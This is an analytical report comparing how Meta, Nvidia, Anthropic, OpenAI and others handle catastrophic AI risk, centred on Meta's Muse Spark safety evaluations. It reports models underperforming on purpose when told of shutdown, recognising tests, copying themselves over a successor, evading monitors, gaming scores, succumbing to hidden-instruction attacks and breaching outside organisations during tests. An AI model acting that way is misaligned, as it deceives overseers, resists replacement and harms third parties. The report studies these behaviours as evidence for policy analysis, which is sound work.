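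Meta tested whether attackers could get Spark and the Meta AI product to answer 202 other harmful requests, covering ten kinds of harm. In one attack, an AI attacker held conversations with each model and learned from failed attempts. Together, this attack and several simpler ones got harmful answers to 44.6% of the requests from Spark alone and 52.0% from the Meta AI product. Meta traced most of the difference to the product's standing instructions, which made Spark more willing to comply. Before Meta revised those instructions, the product gave harmful answers to 63% of the requests.

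In the earlier example of an attacker who needs ten particular answers, the chance of success depends heavily on the attack method. If the product refuses 92.6% of the time and the attacker tries each question three times, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 1 in 7 million. If the attacker can adapt and eventually succeeds on 52% of questions, the chance is about 1 in 700. Spark's biology refusals are probably stronger than its general ones, so 1 in 700 is likely too high. But Meta says in its framework that it will consider attackers who use the best available techniques, and five fixed tricks are a weak test of what such attackers could do.

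Meta gave its testers more direct access than the public had. It argues that automated attacks would be much harder in the actual product, where attackers had to type into a chat window and Meta could monitor them. This argument makes the moderate rating more reasonable, but it depends on monitoring whose results Meta did not publish.

The ratings for hacking and AI research are easier to defend. Spark solved about 70% of isolated hacking challenges but none of the ten that required it to break through a whole network. It won a medal in 15.8% of a set of past machine-learning competitions. Meta treats 60% as a sign that a model could automate important parts of AI research. Spark had 24 hours for each competition but stopped after about four hours on average. In November, Wang forecast that future systems would automate all AI research, but Meta's own model was a long way from that in April.

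### Whether the 50% limit applied

In Agentic Misalignment, a test set in fictional workplaces, Spark acted harmfully 47.7% of the time, just within Meta's limit. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never acted harmfully in the same test.

The limit may not have applied to Spark. Meta applies it only to models that reach certain "checkpoint" abilities. One of the two examples it gives is completing most programming tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. Spark solved 42.9% of a set of tasks that take more than one hour, so it probably lacked this ability.

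The other example is carrying out a hidden malicious task without doing the user's task any worse. Spark could not do this either. Its success rate on users' tasks fell from 81.7% to 49.2% when it also had a hidden task, often because it stopped after finishing the hidden one.

But the framework's longer list of checkpoints includes the ability to deliberately do badly on chosen tests, and Spark seems to have had this ability. When evaluators told it to underperform on chemistry and biology questions and answer general questions normally, its accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points on the chemistry and biology questions and by less than half a point on the general ones. If this ability counts as a checkpoint for the 50% limit, Spark passed by 2.3 points. If it does not, Meta could have released Spark even with a score of 60%.

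The framework calls for harder tests when a model reaches any checkpoint, and Meta ran some. It told Spark to underperform without revealing this in its written reasoning, and an automated monitor still caught 91% to 94% of the successful attempts with few false alarms. The framework treats such underperformance as a serious danger when a model can consistently avoid detection, so the result supports the moderate rating for loss of control.

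Meta also notes that Spark could do little in the Meta AI product beyond answering questions, so it had few chances to act on any harmful tendency. That is a fair reason to release Spark as a chat assistant, but it would not justify releasing it as an agent.

The timing also makes the limit less convincing. Meta published the 50% limit on the same day that it released Spark, which scored just under it, so Meta probably already knew Spark's approximate score. It may have chosen 50% for independent reasons, but a limit that a company sets after seeing a model's score can restrain only later models.

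### Signs that Muse Spark recognized its tests

Relying on any of these scores means assuming that Spark behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that Spark often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test. Spark showed more of this "evaluation awareness" than any model Apollo had examined before.

Meta then looked for the same behavior in its own testing. Suspicion of being tested appeared in 19.8% of Spark's samples from publicly available tests but only 2.0% of those from internal tests. One possible reason is that public tests, or discussions of them, had appeared in Spark's training data. Another is that many public tests are artificial. When evaluators asked Spark to identify tests, its answers cited features such as "contrived crisis scenarios".

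A model can notice a test without changing its behaviour, so Meta followed up by checking for changes in behaviour. It found evidence of them in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three measured dangerous abilities or affected the decision to launch, and they mainly involved outside evaluations whose materials were public.

The evidence on chemical and biological weapons is moderately reassuring. The main worry would be that Spark had deliberately underperformed in those tests, but its responses expressed suspicion at most 2.1% of the time. Meta still rated it high-risk, so underperformance could have changed the rating only by hiding a critical risk.

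Meta concentrated its tests for deliberate underperformance on chemistry and biology. A hidden ability could have mattered more for hacking and loss of control, where Meta gave Spark the lowest rating. Spark's ordinary programming scores were also below its rivals', so it was probably not hiding great skill at hacking. A later model with stronger programming skills would need tests for deliberate underperformance in hacking and loss of control.

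The result on harmful actions is more fragile. If, in just one case in 40, Spark had refrained from a harmful act because it suspected a test, its true rate of harmful acts would have been above 50%. Suspicion could also have raised the measured rate, since a model that thinks a workplace is fictional might misbehave because nothing is at stake.

Meta's method can detect Spark's suspicion only when Spark writes it down. Meta acknowledges this and adds that a sufficiently capable model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible.

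In the experiment with the highest stakes, evaluators told Spark that previous versions had been shut down for showing too much expertise. Spark considered hiding its abilities in 15.2% of cases, and its accuracy on chemistry and biology fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant in only two of the six sets of questions. Apollo found a larger effect, a 32% rate of underperformance, in tests that explained how the results would affect the model's release.

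Apollo also gave Spark a goal and strongly pressed the model to achieve it. Spark then learned from company messages that a model with different aims was about to replace it and was already on a server Spark could reach. Spark often copied itself to that server and replaced its successor. As in Russell's coffee robot example, an assigned goal was enough to make the model preserve itself. Meta points out that the scenario was simple and artificial, and that nobody was monitoring the model.

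Those are good reasons not to treat the result as a forecast. But the result could not have changed Spark's rating anyway, because Meta's framework has no risk threshold for a model that copies itself elsewhere.

### Later versions of Muse Spark

In June Meta added Muse Spark Contemplating, which spends longer on a question and has several agents work on it together. Meta kept the same ratings and safeguards. The new version refused 95.4% of the BioTIER requests and scored 82.5% on MASK, slightly worse than the original on both but well within the limits.

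Meta did not repeat its practical hacking tests for this version. It assumed the model would do about as well as the original, because people could use it only in a chat window without the software tools that such attacks require. That assumption is reasonable for the product Meta released, but the results could not justify releasing a version with those tools.

Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, was a larger change. Outside developers could now connect the model to their own software and let it use tools. The model was also much better at hacking. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it succeeded 92.9% of the time on a single attempt, up from 65.4% in April. Meta could no longer rule out that, before safeguards were applied, the model was high-risk for hacking.

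This rating was cautious. On a test of longer and more realistic attacks, version 1.1 succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Meta could have used that result to argue for a moderate rating, but it rated the risk moderate or lower only after adding safeguards.

Several weaknesses from April had almost disappeared. In tests where attackers hide instructions for an agent in material such as emails, the attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time against the original Spark and 0.7% of the time against version 1.1. The rate of harmful actions in the invented workplaces fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. Meta had good reason to fix these faults before it let the model act for people. The workplace test is public, though, so a model might do well partly because it recognizes the scenarios. Tests that Meta and its rivals had never seen would be better evidence.

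The rating for loss of control stayed at moderate or lower, but one of the reasons for it had weakened. In April Meta had cited Spark's limited ability to understand its own situation, such as whether it was operating under particular restrictions. Version 1.1 scored 55.1% on a test of that ability, up from 29.3% for the original. The other reason, that the model rarely completed a hidden task without a monitor noticing, still held. Version 1.1 did so 6.8% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the original.

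### The breach during testing

In August 2026, CNN reported in "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing" that Meta had had the same kind of failure as OpenAI. A month later, Zuckerberg claimed that each company can manage safety alone. The breach is at odds with that claim, since the hacked company had no say in how Meta ran its tests.

The breach also exposed a weakness in the framework, because Meta's main decisions concern what to release and this harm happened during a test. Filters on a finished product don't protect anyone from a model that is still being evaluated. Meta promises in the framework to write risk reports on internal use, but it would share them with the authorities "as appropriate", so the public may never see them.

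If Meta had already published a report on the model involved, its rules would require a prompt update after a major incident. Meta has not defined "major", but a break-in at another company ought to qualify, even if it did little damage, because the containment failed. Meta also promises to describe in a model's report the risks it observed during internal use, so the breach should appear in the report on any model that Meta later releases from that work.

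The breach shows that a developer can follow its release rules and still harm outsiders. A single breach does not show that Meta was more careless than its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents that summer, and companies that test hacking skills more often have more chances to make this mistake.

### The delay that Zuckerberg cites

Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown in September, arguing that companies can restrain themselves. His main evidence was that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months. Wang repeated the claim in November. Both men run the company whose caution is in question, so their word alone is weak evidence.

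Meta's reports offer some evidence that the company waited for a safety problem to improve before releasing a model for agents. In April, Meta wrote that it would make Spark more resistant to hidden instructions and other attacks before giving it greater power to act. It released version 1.1 for agents 92 days after the original launch, and by then those attacks succeeded far less often.

However, the reports also come from Meta, and they cover test results rather than schedules. They would look the same if Meta had always planned to launch a chat assistant in April and an agent in July, with no delay. Some of the fixes also made the agent a better product, since few people would want an assistant that obeys instructions in a stranger's email.

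A dated plan from before the delay, together with the test result that led Meta to change it, would be better evidence. An outside evaluator who had seen both could confirm the delay without revealing trade secrets. Even a confirmed delay would only show that Meta was willing to wait once, when it could bear the consequences. The delay would be stronger evidence of restraint if a rival had released a similar agent in the meantime and Meta had still waited.

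### Muse Glimmer

On 10 August 2026, the day Zuckerberg published his essay on the dangers of concentrated power, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that people can run on their own machines and use as a coding or personal assistant. Meta distilled it from the larger Muse models and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and change it with few restrictions and so addresses one of the complaints about Llama's licences.

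Glimmer is probably not a "frontier" model under Meta's rules. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. By that estimate, a model of Glimmer's size would have to train on about 560 trillion tokens to reach Meta's threshold of 10^26 operations, far more than developers normally use.

A smaller model can still count as frontier if it is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, such as Muse Spark. Glimmer seems weaker than Spark, at least at programming. It scored 51.7% on a test of command-line work, and Spark scored 59.0% on an earlier version. Programming ability is a poor guide to knowledge of viruses, so results for Glimmer on the virology test that Meta gave Spark would be better evidence.

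If Glimmer falls outside the framework, Meta does not have to publish a preparedness report or rate the model's risk before and after safeguards. This is sensible for most small models. But a small model that learns from a high-risk one through distillation may pick up some of its dangerous knowledge, and the rules have no separate test for this.

The two safety results in the Hugging Face announcement concern everyday risks. One measures whether Glimmer reveals private information in the wrong setting. The other measures whether it follows instructions that an attacker has hidden, and attackers succeeded 28.4% of the time. Neither result shows whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

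People can also retrain Glimmer cheaply. Hugging Face says a light form of fine-tuning needs only one Nvidia H100 processor. At about $4 an hour, the price implied by Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, a full day of training would cost less than $100. Any refusals Meta trained into the model may therefore offer little protection against anyone who wants to remove them.

The marginal risk is still probably small, because an attacker who could not get Glimmer could use a close substitute, Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B. The two models are about the same size, and Qwen scored 77.2% on a widely used programming test on which Glimmer scored 76.0%. Qwen also did better at the command line, while Glimmer did better at using several software tools together.

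### The promised Spark weights

Publishing the weights of a Spark model would be a much bigger step, because Meta had already found that the closed versions were high-risk without safeguards. The company promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark Open, the open-weight model that Mint reported on, may be that model under another name.

Meta's earlier results were not enough to meet its rules for open release. Meta did not test what would happen if the original Spark were retrained for harmful purposes, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. Meta made the same assumption for Contemplating. The 98.0% refusal rate also depended on filters that an open release would lack.

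The most useful new evidence would come from repeating the weapons tasks after evaluators had retrained the model as an attacker would. If the model still gave enabling answers to half of the biological tasks, a high refusal rate before retraining would offer very little reassurance.

Outsiders should find those results in the updated report that Meta promises when a closed model becomes an open one.

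### Why Meta closed Spark and then returned to open weights

Meta's leaders have given safety as a reason for being more selective about open releases. Commercial interest and competition from Chinese open models could also explain the company's choices, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

If safety was the main reason, we would expect Meta to have closed its models when they became more dangerous, and then to have opened only weaker ones or ones whose safeguards survive retraining. The record fits this fairly well. Spark scored nearly twice as high as Llama 4 Maverick on the virology test and was the first Meta model with a published rating of "high". Glimmer, which Meta did open, is smaller and seems to be weaker.

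The timing fits the safety explanation less well. Zuckerberg was already moving away from openness in July 2025, when he warned that Meta would be careful about open releases. That was more than eight months before Spark came out, too early for Meta to have had its final results, though he may have been anticipating them. Safety also does not explain why Meta would want to open any version of Spark a few months later, unless its engineers had found a way to make the safeguards last.

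If commercial interest was the main reason for Meta's release decisions, one would expect the company to keep its best models closed, charge for access to them and give away models that do not compete with them. Meta began offering Spark to outside developers in July and published only the smaller Glimmer in August. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that open releases did not hurt Meta because it did not sell access to its models. Now that Meta offers developers access to Spark, a free copy could take away customers.

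Commercial interest explains the whole pattern with the fewest assumptions, but concern about safety would produce much the same pattern, because a company's most capable model is usually both its most valuable and its most dangerous. The two explanations predict different decisions for a model that is valuable but not dangerous, such as an excellent video generator that cannot provide information about viruses. A company worried mainly about catastrophic risk could publish it, while one worried mainly about revenue would keep it closed.

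Competition from China helps explain why Meta returned to open models, but not why it closed Spark in April. Chinese companies already had strong open models by then, so a company that cared most about competing with them would have kept publishing its own. Meta later released Glimmer under a permissive licence and compared its benchmark results with Alibaba's, and Zuckerberg has said that he wants American open models to be the best in the world. If competition is his main reason for releasing open models, Meta's next ones should become more capable whenever Chinese ones do, whatever Meta's safety tests find.

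Most likely, commercial interest and safety both favoured closing Spark, and Chinese competition then gave Meta a reason to publish something. Muse Spark Open should help show how much safety mattered. If Meta publishes strong results from hostile retraining tests, or holds back a version that fails them, safety is affecting its decisions. If it opens a model about as capable as the closed Spark with only refusal scores as evidence, competition probably mattered more.

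## Whether leaders' views predict what their firms do

Meta's record alone cannot show whether Zuckerberg's views have made the company less careful, since commercial interest and Chinese competition could explain many of the same decisions. Comparing Meta with other companies may help test the hypothesis that a company whose leader dismisses catastrophic risk takes fewer precautions than an equally capable company whose leader takes the risk seriously.

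A leader's views on catastrophic AI risk may not predict what the firm does. An executive who puts the chance of disaster at zero has no reason to delay a product to reduce it, but customers, courts and his own engineers may give him other reasons to delay. A rival who fears AI may still release a model early because he thinks losing the race would be more dangerous.

### What would count as evidence

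Having a safety framework proves little. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including Meta and Nvidia. It is more useful to know which dangers a framework covers and what the company must do when it finds one. Tests before release are better evidence, especially if outsiders run them, because they take time and can produce unwelcome results. Reporting failures promptly also counts in a company's favour.

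Counts of reported incidents can mislead. Suppose one company has 10 incidents, notices 8 and reports all 8, while another has 20, notices 8 and reports 4. The second company has twice as many incidents as the first but would appear to have half as many.

Companies' positions on new laws are partly circular as evidence, because the definition of dismissal used here includes rejecting constraints. A company's opposition to such laws is more informative when its leader warns of catastrophe.

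Leaders also change what they say. In August, Huang said that AI laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and weeks later he gave his forecast of zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). Anyone who used the August remark to predict Nvidia's conduct would have expected a more cautious company.

### Nvidia's rules for its own models

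*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules that Nvidia has applied since August 2025. Staff score each product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its abilities and how independently it acts. The highest score determines how much scrutiny the product gets.

| Level | Examples | What Nvidia requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Translation, text generation, use in shops or schools | Engineers document test results |
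| 3 | Discovery of new molecules, use in healthcare or transport | Engineers also document safeguards and review them periodically |
| 4 | Many distinct abilities, use in defence | A detailed assessment and approval by the head of the business unit |
| 5 | Many undefined abilities, or agents that act without the user's approval | A detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as Nvidia's ethics committee |

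Nvidia's rules are stricter than Meta's in one respect. Ordinary safeguards cannot lower a product's risk level, whereas Meta can release a high-risk model once it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Nvidia can, however, lower the level by technically restricting a model to the conditions it was tested in. This does not work well for open weights because users can remove the restriction, and Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that fewer ways exist to reduce the risks of a model that people can download.

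The levels also leave room for judgement. An open language model could be at level 2 because it generates text, or at level 5 because nobody can list everything it might do. At level 2, engineers only have to document their test results.

In the detailed assessment, staff give each hazard a score between 1 and 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

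Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2. Staff might rate a pandemic caused with a model's help as very unlikely (1), permanent (2), rapid (1), hard to detect (1) and random (2), which gives a score of 1 × (2 + 1) × (1 + 2), or 9. If a chatbot misreads invoices, they might rate its errors as very likely (4), brief (0.5), instantaneous (2), hard to detect (1) and evenly spread (1), which gives 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (1 + 1), or 20.

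The invoices score more than twice as high as the pandemic because the formula has no term for how many people a hazard would hurt. This is a serious flaw in a method for assessing catastrophic risk, particularly as Nvidia intends the scores mainly for comparing risks. But Nvidia also plans to test frontier models separately against extreme scenarios, which might catch what the formula misses.

Simkin and colleagues list four hazards that frontier models might present: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. They do not list loss of control, which was also missing from Meta's 2025 framework.

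In 2025 Nvidia said it was not developing any frontier models, which it defined as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence. In December 2026 it announced its Nemotron 4 models and claimed "frontier-class accuracy" for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. Nvidia might still say that Nemotron 4 is not a frontier model, because a model can match the most advanced ones without exceeding them. But it would be odd to advertise a model as frontier-class and assess it as less than that.

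Nvidia puts the results of its risk assessments in its model cards, the documents that accompany each release. For Nemotron 4, the most useful entries would be its risk level, who approved it, and how much it could help with weapons or hacking if an attacker retrained it. Those entries would show what Huang meant when he told senators that open and closed models alike need "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards".

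iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material that a model was reading. An earlier Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, was the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 94.3%. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 2.3% within 15 attacks. If Nemotron's rate also allows 15 attacks, and they are independent, each had about a 17% chance of success, since 1 − (1 − 0.17)^15 ≈ 0.94.

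The test measures how easily an outsider can hijack an agent, which is only part of catastrophic risk. Open models generally did worse on it than closed ones. Nvidia also helped Gray Swan develop twelve new safety tests. It probably would not pay to measure the problem if it wanted to ignore it, though it has not yet fixed it.

### What caution could mean for a chip supplier

Nvidia's own models are probably a small part of its influence on catastrophic risk. Nearly every developer uses its chips, so it could in theory refuse to supply a reckless developer. In October 2026, Huang said he would stop supplying a customer that was building unsafe AI (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*). He then set limits on this, and his preferred remedy was to accelerate.

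Huang's promise is hard to assess without a definition of "unsafe". *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity* (Nolan, 2026) reports that at about the same time he said AI was "completely in our control" and that he wanted no cybersecurity incidents at all. If any such incident counts as unsafe, he already had reason to consider cutting off OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models had all broken into other organisations' systems that year.

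Cutting off a customer would also take time to have much effect. The customer's existing chips would keep working, and 100,000 of them could train a model at Meta's 10^26 threshold about once a month. The customer could also turn to other suppliers. The threat would be most effective against a developer that needed much more hardware for its next model.

To reliably cut off a careless developer, Nvidia would also have to know where its chips are and who is renting them. On 3 December 2026 Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee about reports that people had smuggled advanced Nvidia chips into China. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). These allegations concern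 export controls and have little to do with whether anyone's AI is dangerous, but they bear on whether Nvidia can tell who uses its chips.

A more cautious supplier could build chips that report their location, require data centres to check who rents large amounts of computing power, or make new deliveries conditional on an outside safety audit. Each measure would cost Nvidia sales or annoy its customers, so adopting one would be good evidence that it took the risk seriously. After the hearing, Huang said Nvidia needed to work with the government and keep safety in mind, according to NDTV Profit's *'Sorry About That'*, but that statement did not commit Nvidia to any of these measures.

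Nvidia gained another kind of influence when it bought Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It promised to leave the site open, as The Next Web reported in "Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open" (September 2026). Tom's Hardware notes that the site hosts a downloadable version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a powerful Chinese model, with the model's safeguards removed. Such a version is useful to both security researchers and criminals.

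Nvidia could require people who want the most capable altered models to identify themselves. This would inconvenience casual users, though determined ones would find copies elsewhere. Nvidia's choice will be a useful test of whether Huang's views predict what the company does, because the restriction would cost the company little but conflict with his belief in openness.

Nvidia has done the most to prevent agents from breaking out of their limits, with the safety platform it released in September. Hong quotes an Nvidia vice president as saying that the company's claim about the Hugging Face attack holds only if developers had used the platform early in their testing. Nvidia profits from selling the platform, but it is still a real precaution from a company whose leader dismisses catastrophic AI risk.

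Huang's view explains Nvidia's actions better than it may seem to. According to Whiteside's *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*, Huang attributes the recent incidents to AI companies' move from experiments to products, and compares the safety work they need to that of airlines. He expects agents to fail the way machines do, so Nvidia makes equipment to contain them. He does not expect anyone to lose control of AI permanently, and Nvidia's list of hazards does not include that possibility.

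### Meta's dealings with Europe and American lawmakers

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, the charity that Aguirre heads, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the code. Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

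If Meta had objected only to other parts of the code, such as those on copyright, it could have signed just the safety chapter, as xAI did. Its refusal is therefore some evidence that it did not want the safety duties either, which include reporting serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. However, the AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs, and California already requires it to report critical incidents within 15 days.

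The French company Mistral fits the hypothesis poorly. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics", yet Mistral signed the code. As a European company, it may have had more to lose by antagonizing its own regulators.

In 2024 Meta lobbied against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm before releasing their largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Meta's opposition was consistent with its leaders' views, but the companies with worried leaders were divided. OpenAI and Google DeepMind opposed the bill, although Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had both warned publicly of extreme risks. Anthropic criticised the bill at first and then cautiously supported it, and Musk supported it.

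In 2025 Meta also set up two political committees, one for California and one for other states, to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. It said it would give the committees tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

OpenAI's position is less consistent than either. Its co-founder Greg Brockman helped start Leading the Future, a political committee that has raised more than $125 million and opposes rules such as mandatory testing before release. OpenAI says it does not fund such committees directly, and it endorsed an Illinois bill, SB 315, that requires independent audits. A trade association that includes Meta and Google opposed the bill.

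All these companies agreed more easily on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House, as the Associated Press reported in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026). In the accord, which nobody can enforce in court, they promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to oversee the work.

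TheWrap quotes Wang's claim that Meta was "a leader" on the accord. The claim may well be true, and it fits Zuckerberg's support for outside evaluators. But the signatures are weak evidence of how leaders' views affect their firms, because Huang and Amodei disagree about almost everything else and both their companies signed. Better evidence would be which companies gave their auditor full access and published the findings.

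### Companies whose leaders are worried

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%. If leaders' views determined what their companies did, Anthropic's promises should have become stricter as his warnings grew stronger.

Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing a model whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic turned several binding commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause. Axios' "AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow" (2026) points out that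 these voluntary commitments have begun to erode before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race suggests why a worried leader might do this. In the earlier example, competition limited the leading team's safety level to 0.2. If each team comes to believe its rival is reckless, and its enmity (how much it minds losing) rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limit falls to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises from 80% to 87.5%. Fear of what a rival might do with AI can therefore make a company less careful.

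Anthropic's models have also caused incidents. Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026) reports that three models, one of them internal, broke into real organisations because Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly. The breaches dated back to April. One model published malicious code in a public code library, and 15 systems ran it. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

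Hong lists Google, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the companies with reported cases of rogue agents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and probed American government websites. In these cases the leaders' worry did not prevent basic mistakes in containing an agent. Amodei made a similar point about his own company in September, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. He said companies should look at their own records when a rival has an accident, and added, "I'm sure we're not perfect."

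Governments have also had to act. In June 2026 the American Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release. Officials wanted more caution than the company had shown, though the order does not prove that Anthropic was careless, since it had added safeguards before the release.

OpenAI's pauses, which lost it time and money, are evidence on the other side. The company announced in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported in "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites..." (September 2026) that in September the company paused further training and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after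 internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026) that it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

In a post called "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026), Anthropic said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier forms of training for several weeks.

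These pauses are stronger evidence of caution than Meta's delay to its Muse agent. OpenAI and Anthropic said what they had stopped, and OpenAI gave dates for some of it, whereas Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay only after the agent was out. However, the pauses followed incidents that had already harmed or endangered outsiders, and each company decided for itself when to resume. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. In the AI newsletter *AI #195*, Zvi mentions that release and describes the outside evaluators now working with OpenAI as only "somewhat embedded".

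### Independent safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's grades are the broadest recent comparison, though they do not include Nvidia. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a questionnaire that five companies answered. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall score out of 4.3.

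Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta was fourth with 1.32, up from sixth in the previous edition. Mistral came last with 0.33, and the reviewers considered its leaders the most dismissive of catastrophic AI risk. So far this looks like good evidence that leaders' views predict what their firms do.

The companies in between fit this pattern badly. Musk told a court in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", but xAI scored 0.65, about half of Meta's score. Peng Zhang, who runs the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only one of the companies' chief executives to sign a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Z.ai scored 0.88 and has not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

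Seven of the nine companies have leaders with a fairly clear public view. The five with worried leaders average 1.70, and the two with dismissive leaders, Meta and Mistral, average 0.83. This gap could easily be a coincidence. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven companies, 4 have an average at least as low as Meta and Mistral's, so if views had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 19% of the time.

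The scores are also partly circular, because one indicator measures whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Others cover companies' positions on safety laws and whether they endorsed the statement on superintelligence. All of these are in the information-sharing area. Without that area, the remaining letter grades average about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta, 0.3 for xAI and 0 for Mistral. The order does not change, so circularity is not the main reason for the gap.

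The institute warns that it cannot verify most of what companies say and that they control what they disclose, so a secretive but careful company would get a poor grade. The institute also campaigns against the risks it grades companies on, and its panel includes Stuart Russell, who argued against LeCun in the Facebook thread. Other experts might weigh the same evidence differently. The evidence predates the summer's incidents and pauses, which might have changed several grades.

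The reviewers gave no company more than a D+ for its plans to deal with existential risk, and they gave Meta an F. They therefore rated Meta's plans below those of companies with worried leaders, but they considered all the plans poor.

Gray Swan's tests are a check that depends less on what companies publish. They measured how often models exploited a loophole to get a good score without doing the task, across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. xAI's Grok 4.7 did it 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Models from Nvidia and Z.ai were also among the worst. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore do well on this measure too, but the other companies with worried leaders do not.

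### Stated views and conduct

| Company | Leader's stated view | Main precautions | Failures and retreats | Position on law | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About a 25% chance of catastrophe | Detailed framework; paused some training and tests in 2026 | Dropped its promise to pause alone; breached three organisations in tests | Cautiously backed SB 1047; signed the EU code | 2.66 |
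| OpenAI | Superintelligence could be catastrophic | Broad testing; several pauses; shelved a release | Hugging Face attack; weakened its framework | Opposed SB 1047; backed Illinois's SB 315; signed the EU code | 2.28 |
| Google | Hassabis warns of extreme risks, while Google's chief executive stresses the benefits | Framework covers misalignment and internal use | Reports of rogue agents; weakened its promise to pause | Opposed SB 1047; signed the EU code | 2.01 |
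| Meta | Zuckerberg sees real risks but no need for outside limits; Wang warns of losing control | Framework covers loss of control; detailed reports on Muse Spark | Breach during a test; weakened its promise to pause | Opposed SB 1047; refused the EU code | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Chief executive signed a call to ban superintelligence for now | Some safety research | No published framework | Follows Chinese rules | 0.88 |
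| xAI | Musk says AI could kill everyone | Published framework | Weak tests; no clear authority to stop a release | Musk backed SB 1047; signed part of the EU code | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Warnings are "distraction tactics" | Few | No published framework | Signed the EU code | 0.33 |
| Nvidia | "0% chance" that the world ends in 2030 | Framework without loss of control; platform for containing agents | Very vulnerable open model | Existing law is enough until somebody shows a gap | Not graded |

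Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House accord.

### How far the hypothesis holds

Leaders' views alone are a poor predictor of how careful their firms are. Leaders who worry about catastrophic AI risk run some of the most careful companies in the table and some of the least careful. Their worry may help make a company careful, but it is not enough.

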